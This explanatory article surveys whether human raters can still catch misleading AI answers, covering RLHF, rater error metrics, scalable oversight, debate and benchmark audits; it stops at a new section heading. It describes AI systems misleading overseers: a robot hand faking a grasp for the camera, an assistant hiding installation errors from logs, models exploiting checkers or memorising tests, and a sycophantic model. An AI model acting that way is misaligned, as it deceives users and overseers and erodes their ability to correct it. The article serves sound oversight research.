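# Can human raters still catch misleading answers as AI models outpace them?

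## What raters judge and how their mistakes are counted

Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are programs that write text and computer code in response to requests. Their developers hire people, called raters, to judge what the models write. Developers use these judgments to train models to give answers people approve of, and to decide whether a new model is better than the previous one. Researchers also call raters evaluators, judges or labellers.

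Both uses assume that raters can tell a right answer from a wrong one. This was easier to assume when any careful reader could see a model's mistakes. Models now write long programs and scientific arguments, and a rater may approve an answer that only looks correct. Such an answer is misleading because it leads the rater to a wrong judgment, whether or not the model intended it to.

### From a rating to a trained model

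The usual way to train on human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Its modern form goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on the choices of contractors. The contractors watched two clips of one to two seconds each and picked the better one. Each choice took them three to five seconds. Asking a person about every movement would have been impractical, so the team trained a second program, called a reward model, to predict the contractors' choices, and then trained the system on the reward model's scores. To allow for human error, the team assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, however clear the difference between the clips.

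OpenAI then applied the method to a general-purpose language model. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors, who began by writing good answers for the model to imitate. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's own answers to the same request, and the team trained a reward model on rankings for about 33,000 requests. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the difference between two scores stands for the probability that a rater prefers one answer to the other:

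P(rater prefers answer 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Equal scores mean a rater is equally likely to prefer either answer, and a two-point lead means an 88% chance of preferring the higher-scoring one. Finally, an algorithm adjusted the language model so that its answers scored higher, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. If raters prefer a wrong answer that reads well, the reward model scores it higher and this last step makes such answers more common, with no later step to correct the mistake.

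*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes later methods that adjust the model directly on the preference data, without a reward model. In mathematics and programming, a program often replaces the rater by comparing the final answer with a key or running the code against tests. According to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, most open reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, are now trained with this kind of automatic check.

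Human approval still shapes AI products. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the company's training rewards answers for being correct, safe and liked by users, among other things. In April 2025 OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from ChatGPT users to these rewards, along with other changes, and the resulting model flattered people and validated their doubts. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in a small trial liked it, and began to withdraw it three days later. People also do much of the evaluating outside the large laboratories. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed AI systems, 74% of which rely primarily on human evaluation.

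### Correctness, verdict and prediction

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported that RLHF made wrong answers more convincing, a finding that other researchers dispute. The paper distinguishes between whether an answer is correct, what a rater with limited time says about it, and what the reward model predicts a rater would say. RLHF directly optimizes only for the reward model's prediction. Errors can enter when the rater misses a flaw, and again when the reward model imitates raters imperfectly.

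Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward models predicted the choices of the raters who had supplied the training data 72.4% of the time, and those of raters whose choices were not in the training data 69.6% of the time. Two raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so a reward model predicted a rater's choice about as well as another rater would have. These figures don't measure whether the choices were correct. If raters all overlook the same flaw, they will still agree with each other, and a reward model that copies them will look accurate.

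Researchers measure how often raters are wrong by comparing their judgments with a gold label, an answer treated as true. Wen and colleagues took their gold labels from groups of readers without a time limit, for questions about a long passage, and from test suites, for programs. Gold labels are sometimes wrong too. Gupta and Joshi report errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, and in about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a collection of judgments on the individual steps of mathematical solutions. When the gold label is wrong, a rater who judged correctly is counted as mistaken.

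With gold labels in hand, researchers can count raters' mistakes in several ways:

- The false-approval rate is the share of wrong answers that raters judge correct. Many papers call it the human false positive rate.
- The evaluation error rate is the share of all answers, right and wrong, that raters misjudge. It therefore includes correct answers that they reject.
- The approval gap is how much more often raters approve correct answers than wrong ones, in percentage points. Statisticians know it as Youden's index.
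- The wrong share of approved answers is what remains for the person who acts on a rater's approval.

### Two models compared

In a made-up example, two models each answer 100 questions. Model A gets 60 right and model B gets 90 right. Raters approve 90% of each model's correct answers, but they approve 30% of A's wrong answers and 60% of B's.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers approved | 54 of 60 | 81 of 90 |
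| Wrong answers approved | 12 of 40 | 6 of 10 |
| False-approval rate | 30% | 60% |
| Evaluation error rate | 18% | 15% |
| Wrong share of approved answers | 18% | 7% |
| Approval gap | 60 points | 30 points |

Raters approve more than half of B's wrong answers, but people who act on approved answers are still better off with B. The evaluation error rate is also lower with B, because B gives raters so few wrong answers to misjudge. A researcher who published only that rate would conclude that raters were doing better.

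The arithmetic behind the wrong share is short. Let c be the share of answers that are correct, t the share of correct answers that raters approve, and f the false-approval rate. Then

wrong share of approved answers = (1 − c)f / (ct + (1 − c)f).

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) uses this formula for automatic checks on mathematical reasoning but assumes, more simply, that every correct answer passes (t = 1). The model's own accuracy has the largest effect on the result. Even if raters approved all ten of B's wrong answers, 11% of its approved answers would be wrong, still well below A's 18%.

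The formula gives an average over easy and hard tasks, which can hide poor results on the hard ones. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, human experts re-examined solutions that had passed an automatic check and found 28% of them wrong on the problems that needed the fewest attempts and 49% on those that needed the most. The total number of mistakes also depends on volume. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency that halves its error rate while AI-assisted development triples the applications it receives, so harmful approvals rise by half. Similarly, if people ask Model B three times as many questions as they asked A, they accept 18 wrong answers instead of 12.

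A developer who trains on approval is instead concerned with how strongly approval still favours correct answers, which the approval gap measures. If a rater compares a correct answer with a wrong one by judging each separately and tossing a coin when the verdicts match, the rater picks the correct answer 80% of the time for A and 65% for B. In each case, this is 50% plus half the approval gap. Pairs with one correct and one wrong answer also become scarcer as a model improves, falling from 48 in every 100 random pairs for A to 18 for B.

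Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what the gap does to training. They studied a common algorithm that compares a group of answers to the same request and reinforces those with above-average reward. If p is the probability of a wrong answer, J the approval gap written as a fraction, σ the standard deviation of the rewards and η the learning rate, then

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)².

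When J is positive, training gradually eliminates wrong answers, and a smaller J only slows this down. When J is zero, the share of wrong answers drifts in no consistent direction, and when J is negative, it grows. With B's figures, and assuming for simplicity that every question resembles the average one, wrong answers disappear about 45% more slowly than they would if J had stayed at 60 points. It would be more serious if raters approved all ten of B's errors. J would then be minus 10 points, so training would make B worse, even though its approved answers are safer to use than A's.

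Rad and colleagues tested the theory by corrupting rewards at random while a small model learned to write Python code, and they saw the predicted reversal at zero. But human raters do not err at random, and Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error matters more than its frequency. In one experiment they review, a model trained with rewards reversed on 40% of questions still scored 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% with clean rewards. In another, the checker accepted any answer that contained a particular word, so the model learned to produce the word and its success rate fell from 86% to under 1%. The approval gap measured before training can therefore look adequate even when raters share a weakness that the model will learn to exploit.

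The doubled false-approval rate in the example also doesn't prove that raters have lost skill, because the thirty errors that B no longer makes may have been the easy ones to spot. Wen and colleagues partly guarded against this problem by computing the rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

### How raters fall behind

A false-approval rate of 60% can have different causes. A rater may not understand the work. Someone who cannot follow a proof will not find the faulty step, and extra hours help little. Or a rater may understand the work but lack the time to check it, in which case the remedy is more time or less to read. Wen and colleagues gave their raters three minutes for a question about a passage of some 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and ten minutes for a program.

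Even raters with enough knowledge and time may miss errors because they see too few to stay alert. Psychologists who study visual search call this the low-prevalence effect. When Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of displays that contained a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that the effect also occurs in trained radiologists and airport security officers. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls and asked them at intervals whether they were thinking about the task. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for the bulk of the effect.

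The effect also reaches the people who label data for AI systems. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When one image in ten showed a cancerous cell, the same rate at which raters meet errors from model B, individual students missed 51.1% of them. Majority votes among seven students missed even more, because when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, the usual safeguard of adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. The team also ran a field experiment on a commercial labelling platform, where workers receive feedback on some images whose answers are known. Raising the share of cancerous cells among those images from 20% to 50% reduced misses in the rest of the work, where the share stayed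 at 20%. All of these experiments used images, so they do not test whether people who read arguments or code lapse in the same way, though that is a plausible inference.

Researchers hold three broad views on whether raters can keep up as models improve. Some expect raters to fall further behind, because training rewards whatever looks right and obvious errors are the first to disappear. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues this for research done by AI, and adds that AI errors may not resemble the human errors that reviewers know. Others think raters can keep up, because people can often recognise a good result that they could not produce (the premise from which Christiano and colleagues began) and can use tools and AI assistance to check it. A third group thinks raters could still understand the errors, but expects them to miss some because they have too much to read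 and too little reason to stay vigilant. Experiments can address the points on which these groups disagree. They can test whether training on approval in itself makes wrong answers more convincing, whether a stronger model's errors are harder to spot in the same amount of time, and whether more time or shorter answers help raters find them. They can also measure how many deliberately planted errors expert reviewers find, and whether raters with AI help catch more mistakes or merely adopt the AI's opinion.

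## The case that raters fall further behind as models improve

The worry that raters will fall behind predates the chatbots it now concerns, and researchers first described it as a problem of limited time. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the example of a robot that cleans offices. Ideally, its designers would reward it according to how happy a user would be after examining the result for a few hours. Nobody can spend hours on every training example, so the designers reward something quicker to check, such as the absence of visible dirt. The robot can then earn its reward by hiding the mess under a rug. The paper uses the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of training a system well when careful judgements are scarce.

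In this version of the problem, evaluators can find the truth with enough effort. Amodei and colleagues therefore suggested combining a few detailed evaluations with many quick ones, so that the system learns which easily observed signs predict the detailed verdict. A cleaning robot would gain nothing by hiding dirt under a rug if the verdict that counts came from someone who looks there. Amodei and colleagues also warned that a sign may stop being reliable once designers train a system on it, a pattern economists call Goodhart's law. For example, a robot that cleans more normally uses more bleach, but a robot rewarded for using bleach may pour it down the drain.

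A year later, experiments produced a real example. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced the work of Christiano and colleagues, describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped raters judge depth. DeepMind's companion announcement, *Learning through human feedback*, presented the method as a way for people to spot and correct undesired behaviour. The robot hand was corrected only because someone noticed the trick.

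Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to judge only what they saw in a clip and to press "can't tell" if they found it hard to evaluate. The team left those comparisons out of the data. The button helps when raters know they are unsure, but a rater fooled by the robot hand has no reason to press it.

In *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano (2019) predicted that machine learning would widen the gap between goals that are easy to measure, such as persuading someone, and goals that are hard to measure, such as helping that person work out what is true. Trial and error works well for persuasion because people can quickly see whether each attempt succeeded, and machine learning can try a huge number of strategies. He expected that people would notice the failures and improve their measures for a while. Eventually, the systems would become too complex for unaided human reasoning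 to repair, and people would have to leave the repairs to trial and error as well.

Ajeya Cotra opens *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) by asking how to train GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model, to give the best health advice it can, using feedback from people who may in some sense understand less than it does (quoted in Rob Bensinger's *MIRI comments on Cotra's "Case for Aligning Narrowly Superhuman Models"*). A few hours of inspection may reveal nothing to such raters. A commenter on Cotra's post thought this was the main difficulty, because people may not understand what they want well enough even to ask the right questions about a design.

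Cotra proposed studying the problem with an experiment called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task that the model does better than the raters but worse than experts, let the raters supervise the model, and ask the experts to check the result. According to *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), the hope is that methods that succeed in these experiments will also work where no expert exists. The paper adds that telling whether supervision has worked will also become harder as models develop.

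### The premises, and where each could fail

The argument that emerges from these texts has five premises.

1. Careful evaluation costs too much to apply to every training example, so developers train on quick judgements. This is false where a program can check the answer. It also does less harm if occasional careful audits are enough, as Amodei and colleagues hoped.
2. Some wrong answers pass a quick judgement about as easily as correct ones. The robot hand shows that this can happen, but such answers may be rare. If nearly all errors leave signs that a hurried reader can see, training has little to exploit.
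3. Training makes approved answers more common, whether or not they are correct. Developers can limit this by stopping early or by strengthening the penalty for moving away from the starting model. In addition, a model that knows the correct answer may find that giving it is the easiest way to win approval.
4. As models improve, their errors become more convincing faster than raters become better at finding them. Christiano's reason is that a stronger system can search through more strategies. However, a stronger model may also explain its reasoning more clearly, and checking an answer may remain easier than producing it.
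5. Repairs do not keep pace. Developers can hire experts, show raters more of the scene or go on collecting judgements during training. When Christiano and colleagues collected judgements only at the start, a program learning the video game Pong sometimes learned to prolong rallies without trying to score. They concluded that feedback has to continue throughout training. Developers can also use AI to help supervise AI. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) considers this a possible solution if the supervisor's capability can grow in proportion to that of the system it supervises, and if the supervisor keeps to the intended goals.

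The first three premises give reason to expect that training will favour some wrong answers, but not that the problem will grow. The claim that raters fall further behind depends on the last two, which are also the least certain. In the comments on his 2019 post, Christiano wrote that his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. Carl Shulman, another commenter, doubted that a long period of gradual decline was stable. He argued that people who had fairly trustworthy AI would immediately use it to build more trustworthy AI and reverse most of the damage.

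### Selection without any change in the rater

The false-approval rate can rise even if raters stay just as skilled and the model learns no new way to mislead them. For example, a hypothetical model gives 50 correct answers, 35 plainly wrong ones and 15 convincingly wrong ones. Raters approve 80% of the correct answers, 30% of the plainly wrong ones and 80% of the convincingly wrong ones. Each round of training multiplies the number of answers of each type by that type's approval rate, then scales the total back to 100.

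In the first round, the 50 correct answers become 40, the 35 plainly wrong ones become 10.5, and the 15 convincingly wrong ones become 12. Dividing each new figure by their total, 62.5, gives the second column of the table.

| | Start | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 64% | 72% | 77% |
| Plainly wrong | 35% | 17% | 7% | 0% |
| Convincingly wrong | 15% | 19% | 21% | 23% |
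| False-approval rate | 45% | 57% | 68% | 80% |
| Approval gap | 35 points | 23 points | 12 points | 0 points |
| Wrong share of approved answers | 36% | 28% | 25% | 23% |

The model becomes more accurate, and its approved answers become safer to use. The false-approval rate rises because training removes the errors that raters were good at catching. The evaluation error rate stays between 32% and 34% throughout. Wen and colleagues compared only questions that a model gets wrong both before and after training, but this does not remove the effect, since the model may have replaced an obvious error with a convincing one on the same question.

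Training can raise accuracy only so far, because raters approve correct and convincingly wrong answers equally often. As plainly wrong answers disappear, the ratio of correct to convincingly wrong answers stays at 50 to 15, so accuracy cannot rise above 50/65, or 77%. At that point the approval gap between correct and wrong answers is zero, so training no longer improves the model. The 77% is an average across questions, and where the model has no correct answer to offer, only convincing errors remain.

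Small changes in how often raters approve convincing errors lead to very different results. Suppose that they approve 85% of them, perhaps because the correct answers sound more hesitant. Accuracy then peaks at about 72% after four rounds and falls to just below 50% by the twentieth. A developer who stopped checking after the fourth round would miss the decline. Raters can reverse it if they learn to catch more of these errors. If they come to approve only 60%, the ratio of convincing errors to correct answers falls by a quarter each round, and accuracy approaches 100%. Even then, the false-approval rate would climb towards 60%, because the few errors left would be convincing ones.

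Raters can learn this way only if they find out that an answer they approved was wrong, which requires a gold label or some later consequence. The example also changes only the proportions of answers that the model already gives, whereas real training can introduce new kinds of error or teach the model to answer questions it used to get wrong.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

In the example above, some answers fool the raters. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) showed that when raters see only part of what the system did, training can favour misleading behaviour even if they reason sensibly. For example, ChatGPT users can rate an answer without seeing the web pages the model consulted. The researchers' blog post of the same name gives the robot hand as an earlier case, since its raters saw the scene from only one angle.

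In the paper's mathematical model, the rater sees some record of the system's work, such as a log file, and forms a belief about what happened. The rater then estimates the value of the work by averaging over the possibilities, and the higher estimate usually wins the comparison, according to the same formula that reward models use. The developer trains the system as if the rater had seen everything. With unlimited comparisons, training then maximises the apparent value of the system's behaviour, J_obs, instead of its true value, J. If E⁺ is the average amount by which raters overestimate the work and E⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate it, then

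J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻.

If the best behaviour is not the one that looks best to raters, the best-looking behaviour has a higher J_obs but a lower J, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. Raters must therefore overestimate it more than the best behaviour, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first case deceptive inflation. They call the second overjustification, meaning that the system gives up real value to avoid being underestimated. They compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting detailing last week's work and leaves no time to discuss the next steps. Neither definition requires the system to intend anything.

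In one of the paper's examples, an assistant has to install a software package and the rater sees only the log. The assistant can attempt the installation normally, attempt it with error messages hidden, or skip it. The paper treats the case in general terms, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose the installation works half the time, and success is worth 6 points, a visible failure −2, a hidden failure −4 and no attempt 0. A normal attempt is then worth 2 points on average, and an attempt with hidden errors only 1.

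If the log does not mention the package, the rater cannot tell whether the assistant skipped the installation or hid a failure. A rater who thinks there is a 25% chance of a hidden failure scores a silent log at −1. An attempt that hides its errors therefore looks worth half of 6 plus half of −1, or 2.5 points, which is more than a normal attempt. Training will favour hiding errors unless the rater thinks there is at least a 50% chance that a silent log means a hidden failure.

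Making raters more suspicious does not always help. In the paper's second example, a normal installation leaves no message if it succeeds and an error message if it fails, while skipping the installation also leaves no message. If raters prefer no message to an error, the normal installation can never look better than skipping it. In simulations, training with a trusting rater produced an assistant that skipped the work, and training with a sceptical rater produced one that filled the log with details the rater did not want. When Lang and colleagues gave the training algorithm information about what the simulated raters could see and what they believed, it found the best behaviour in three of four test cases, although they attributed one of the three to luck. Even this information is not always enough. In the first example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the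 assistant had switched off error messages, so no number of comparisons can show how much the rater would mind the messages being switched off.

The result assumes that the same events always produce the same record, that raters judge by expected value with a fixed amount of randomness, and that training finds the behaviour with the highest apparent value. Lang and colleagues accept that real people do not reason this way, but they expect the practical problems to be at least as bad. A more important assumption is that raters do not know how the system behaves. If they knew this exactly and reasoned perfectly, apparent and true value would be equal. In the first example, a rater who knew that the assistant always hides errors would read a silent log as a failure and correctly value the attempt at 1 point. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, but raters who have learned about a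 particular trick have some of this knowledge. The theorem also does not establish how often the best-looking behaviour differs from the best, or whether the difference grows as models improve. It supports the premise that training can reward misleading behaviour, but not that raters will fall further behind.

### Results that would count against this view

If raters are falling behind, they should approve a larger share of a stronger model's errors than of a weaker model's, given the same questions and the same time. If that share stayed flat over several generations of models, it would be strong evidence that raters are not falling behind, particularly if the models were trained on approval, since such training tends to raise the share by itself. For the same reason, a rising share would be weaker evidence that raters are falling behind.

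Continued training on rater approval should also eventually raise approval without raising accuracy. Researchers can test this by measuring both at intervals, checking accuracy against gold labels the model wasn't trained on. If approval and accuracy kept rising together under much heavier training than developers normally use, convincing errors would be too rare, or too hard for the model to find, to matter much in practice.

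The view also implies that repairs work only for a time. After researchers add a fix like the white lines, further training should lead models to exploit another weakness, and stronger models should do so sooner. A repair that held up as models improved would undermine this claim. So would sandwiching experiments in which experts checked the results and found that non-expert raters, with the same training and tools, supervised each new model as successfully as the last.

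## The case that checking can keep up

The argument that raters fall behind is much weaker if judging an answer takes far less skill and effort than producing it. A model could then improve a great deal before its answers became too hard for people to judge. Researchers who expect judging to be easier often start from an analogy with computer science.

### Finding an answer and checking one

*Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit prime numbers and asking for the two primes back. Finding them is practically impossible, but a computer can check a proposed pair in a split second. Computer scientists place such problems in a class called NP. Roughly, a yes-or-no question belongs to NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's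 length. Questions that a computer can answer quickly without being given a proof form a class called P, which lies within NP. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ, which would mean that some answers are easy to check but hard to find.

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on aligning AI with human intentions, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that checking work is easier than producing it far outside mathematics too. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could not play in, and shoppers can compare phones they could not build. His most detailed example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He estimated that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write, while four reviewers spend about 12 hours in total assessing it. Even so, two committees that judged the same papers agreed on 77% of their decisions to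 accept or reject.

That figure is less impressive than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would still agree on 62.5% of them. At 77% agreement and the same acceptance rate, the second committee would reject nearly half of the papers that the first accepted. Reviewers do better than chance with about one-eightieth of the effort of writing a paper, which is Leike's point, but their agreement does not show that either committee was right. He also lists cases where checking is harder than producing. Writing one's own signature is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine, and poor nutritional supplements flood the market because buyers cannot test them.

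John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, thinks the exceptions are the norm. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, he pointed out that NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the analogy assumes what it is supposed to prove. His counterexample is writing a program that eventually stops. Such programs are easy to write, but no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will stop.

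One commenter replied that nobody has to accept an arbitrary program. A customer who cannot tell whether a program stops can send it back and ask for a clearer one, and raters could do the same with answers they cannot follow. In the earlier example, raters approved 81 of model B's 90 correct answers and 6 of its 10 wrong ones. If they sent back everything they could not follow, they might approve only 45 correct answers and one wrong one. They would lose many good answers, but the approval gap would rise from 30 points to 40, and the wrong share of approved answers would fall from 7% to 2%. The policy does not help when a rater follows a wrong answer and believes it, and Wentworth worries that an adversary would look for exactly those answers.

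The two also disagreed about how much a checker has to catch. Wentworth argued that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem. The commenter answered that delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching bad work. For training, the commenter is right as long as raters still favour correct answers. But a single unnoticed security hole can cause serious harm, so Wentworth's stricter standard fits code that someone is about to run.

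The definition of NP also gives raters reason for caution, because it guarantees a short proof only when the answer is "yes". One input that crashes a program proves that it has a bug, but showing that it has none requires accounting for every input. A rater who approves an answer is usually making the harder kind of claim, that the answer has no serious error.

Wentworth's later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), makes the broader point that people often don't know what to look for. He expects that if he researched almost any object in his house, he would find flaws that he had never noticed and would have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that buyers overlook. A commenter replied that a buyer who spends a few minutes choosing a product can still do well out of it, even if months of study would reveal improvements. This defends delegation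 in general but doesn't answer Wentworth's point about incentives. Training on approval likewise gives a model little incentive to fix faults that raters overlook.

### Helping the checker

Leike expects people to need AI help to check difficult work. In a 2023 talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he said that people would struggle to evaluate an entire code base written by a model, since they already miss many bugs in ordinary code. But if a second model points out a possible bug, the person only has to decide whether it is one. In another talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, he argued that evaluating a task is easier than doing it, so the assistant should be easier to supervise, and people can use further assistants to supervise it. Leike thinks this chain of assistants only has to extend far enough for people to supervise AI systems that do safety research.

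The commenter who had argued with Wentworth made a similar case about security, saying that people find it very hard to tell whether code is secure but can easily confirm a vulnerability once someone points it out. Challenged to produce a vulnerability that stays hard to confirm, Wentworth answered that people would mostly fail to notice such cases, so the absence of known examples proves little. He suggested looking in a contest for obfuscated C code. The commenter cited the Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking programs, and said that laypeople can recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone points them out. Another commenter objected that an assistant that points out one problem after another never establishes that none are left.

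Leike concedes that work designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate. He imagines a malicious AI that plants a hidden flaw in a new model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, which a reviewer who did not know the trick would miss. He adds that reviewers cannot test code by running it if they suspect it is dangerous, and that rewriting it from scratch might be easier than finding the flaw. He also wrote in a forum comment that evaluation is often much harder in philosophy, and that he was not sure it is always easier than generation there.

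In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AI systems take turns making short statements for opposing answers, after which a person decides which system gave the most true and useful information. To work out in theory how far debate could extend a limited judge's reach, they replaced the person with a judge who can do only quick (polynomial-time) computations. Alone, this judge can settle questions in P. With a proof from one adviser, the judge can settle questions in NP. With two debaters who play optimally, the judge can settle every question in PSPACE, which researchers believe is a much larger class. PSPACE covers everything a computer can work out with a limited amount of memory, however long the computation takes.

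A board game shows how this is possible. Suppose the question is whether White can force a win within 40 turns, counting both players' turns, with two possible moves at each turn. The game could go about a trillion ways (2⁴⁰), far too many for the judge to read. Instead, the debater who says White can win plays White, and the other plays Black. White can always win if the claim is true, and Black can always prevent the win if it is false, so the judge only has to look at the end of one game. In an ordinary argument, a debater would challenge one step of the opponent's reasoning, then one part of that step, until the dispute is small enough for the judge to check.

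The result depends on perfect play, which may require more computation than any real model has. The honest debater can lose if a false argument contains a flaw they cannot find. The judge must also decide the last point correctly. A judge who misjudges one final position in a hundred may decide far more than 1% of debates wrongly, because a dishonest debater will steer towards that position. Trials with human judges are needed to measure how much of the theoretical advantage remains in practice.

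### Replacing the rater with a program

Developers don't have to rely on a rater's impression when a program can check the answer. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* argues that tasks that are much easier to verify than to solve have become especially important now that reinforcement learning works in general. But someone still has to decide what the program checks. According to *LLM verification* (2025), it takes little effort to verify that code passes a specific test, but a lot to verify that it fulfils a specification.

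| Check | What a pass establishes | What people must still judge |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | The program gave the expected results on the inputs tried | Whether the tests match what the user asked for |
| Answer key | The final answer matches the stored one | Whether the stored answer is right and the question is clear |
| Formal proof | The formal statement follows from its definitions and assumptions | Whether the formal statement says what its author meant |

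Formal proof relies least on human judgment. A proof assistant such as Lean checks every step of a proof written in its language, so nobody has to follow the argument to know it is valid. But if the assumptions in the formal statement contradict each other, Lean will accept a proof that establishes nothing useful. Wentworth also argues that, for ordinary software, describing in a formal language exactly what the code should do takes at least as much work as writing the code.

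OpenAI found many faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks based on real bug reports. A model sees the report and the existing code, and its fix must pass tests that it cannot see. Software engineers chose the tasks in 2024 from a pool of 1,699, with three engineers independently reviewing each one. For *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers re-examined each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required implementation details that a correct fix did not need, and in another 18.8%, they checked for features that the task description did not mention. One set of tests failed any solution without a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the description.

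The 59.4% does not apply to the whole set, because tests that reject correct work naturally turn up among the tasks that models fail. The 82 or so faulty tasks make up about 16% of the 500. Because the audit covered only tasks that o3 had trouble with, it also provides little evidence about tests that accept wrong solutions, the equivalent of a rater's false approvals. It does show how training on a faulty test could favour memory over a correct fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly call for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's public documentation. OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of those tasks are also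 broken.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had to correct FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote and reviewed. Its earlier second reviews of a random sample found errors in about one problem in 20. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and Epoch believed most of the flags were valid, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. In June, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to the changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports errors in 42% of problems.

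The reviews may have counted errors differently, but the jump from 5% to 42% suggests that expert readers had missed most of the errors. Training a model against the original answers would sometimes have penalised it for being right. But people working with AI found and fixed the errors within weeks, which supports Leike's claim that confirming a flaw is easier than finding one.

### When raters' errors cancel out

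Raters can also provide a useful training signal without being very accurate. If each rater picks the better of two answers 60% of the time and they judge independently, the majority of 11 raters is right about 75% of the time, and the majority of 101 is right about 98% of the time. Training doesn't require 101 raters per answer, because a reward model learns from thousands of judgments on similar answers and averages out much of the noise.

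Averaging removes only the errors that differ from rater to rater. If σ is the typical size of a rater's random error and b is the error that all raters share on a given answer, then after n independent ratings the average has an expected squared error of

b² + σ²/n.

With σ = 2 and b = 1, this is 5 for a single rating and 1.04 for a hundred, and adding more raters cannot bring it below 1.

When raters' judgments are used for training, their errors must also be unrelated to anything in the answer that the model can change. Raters who never speak to each other may all be more lenient towards a confident tone, and a model can learn to sound confident. A team that judges carelessly every Friday afternoon does less lasting damage, even though its members make mistakes together, because the model cannot control when they read its answers.

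When both conditions hold, noise in the ratings slows improvement but doesn't reverse it. If the quality of answers and the errors of raters follow independent bell curves with the same spread, about half of any gain in rated score is a real gain in quality. Larger errors reduce that fraction but leave it above zero. This reasoning fails if raters occasionally make enormous errors, because the highest scores then result mostly from those errors.

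Raters' errors are probably not independent in this sense. Majority voting made results worse for the students who sorted blood cells, and ChatGPT users shared a preference for flattery. The problem is more extreme with automatic checks. A test that requires `get_annotation` returns the same wrong verdict every time, so repeating it cannot average the error away. Raters' errors do not have to be fully independent, but the errors they share must be small enough for correct answers to keep their advantage.

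### What would refute this view

This view would be seriously weakened if researchers found many errors that competent reviewers could not confirm even after someone had pointed them out. The commenter who debated Wentworth proposed looking for flaws that take one hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to recognise, in fields such as software security where an actual attack can show whether a flaw is real. If the time needed to recognise flaws grew faster than the time needed to produce the work as models improved, AI critics would no longer give raters much of an advantage.

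Researchers could evaluate automatic checks by training a model against a set of tests and asking independent experts to examine the solutions that pass. If the share of passing solutions that were wrong rose with further training, and kept rising after each repair to the tests, the checks would be failing in the way that human raters are thought to fail.

Researchers can test the argument about noise by having many raters judge each answer, using answers from different stages of training. Independent errors should mostly produce split votes. If a growing share of the wrong answers won unanimous approval, training would be favoring answers that exploit errors raters share, and hiring more raters of the same kind would not help.

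## The case that attention runs out before understanding does

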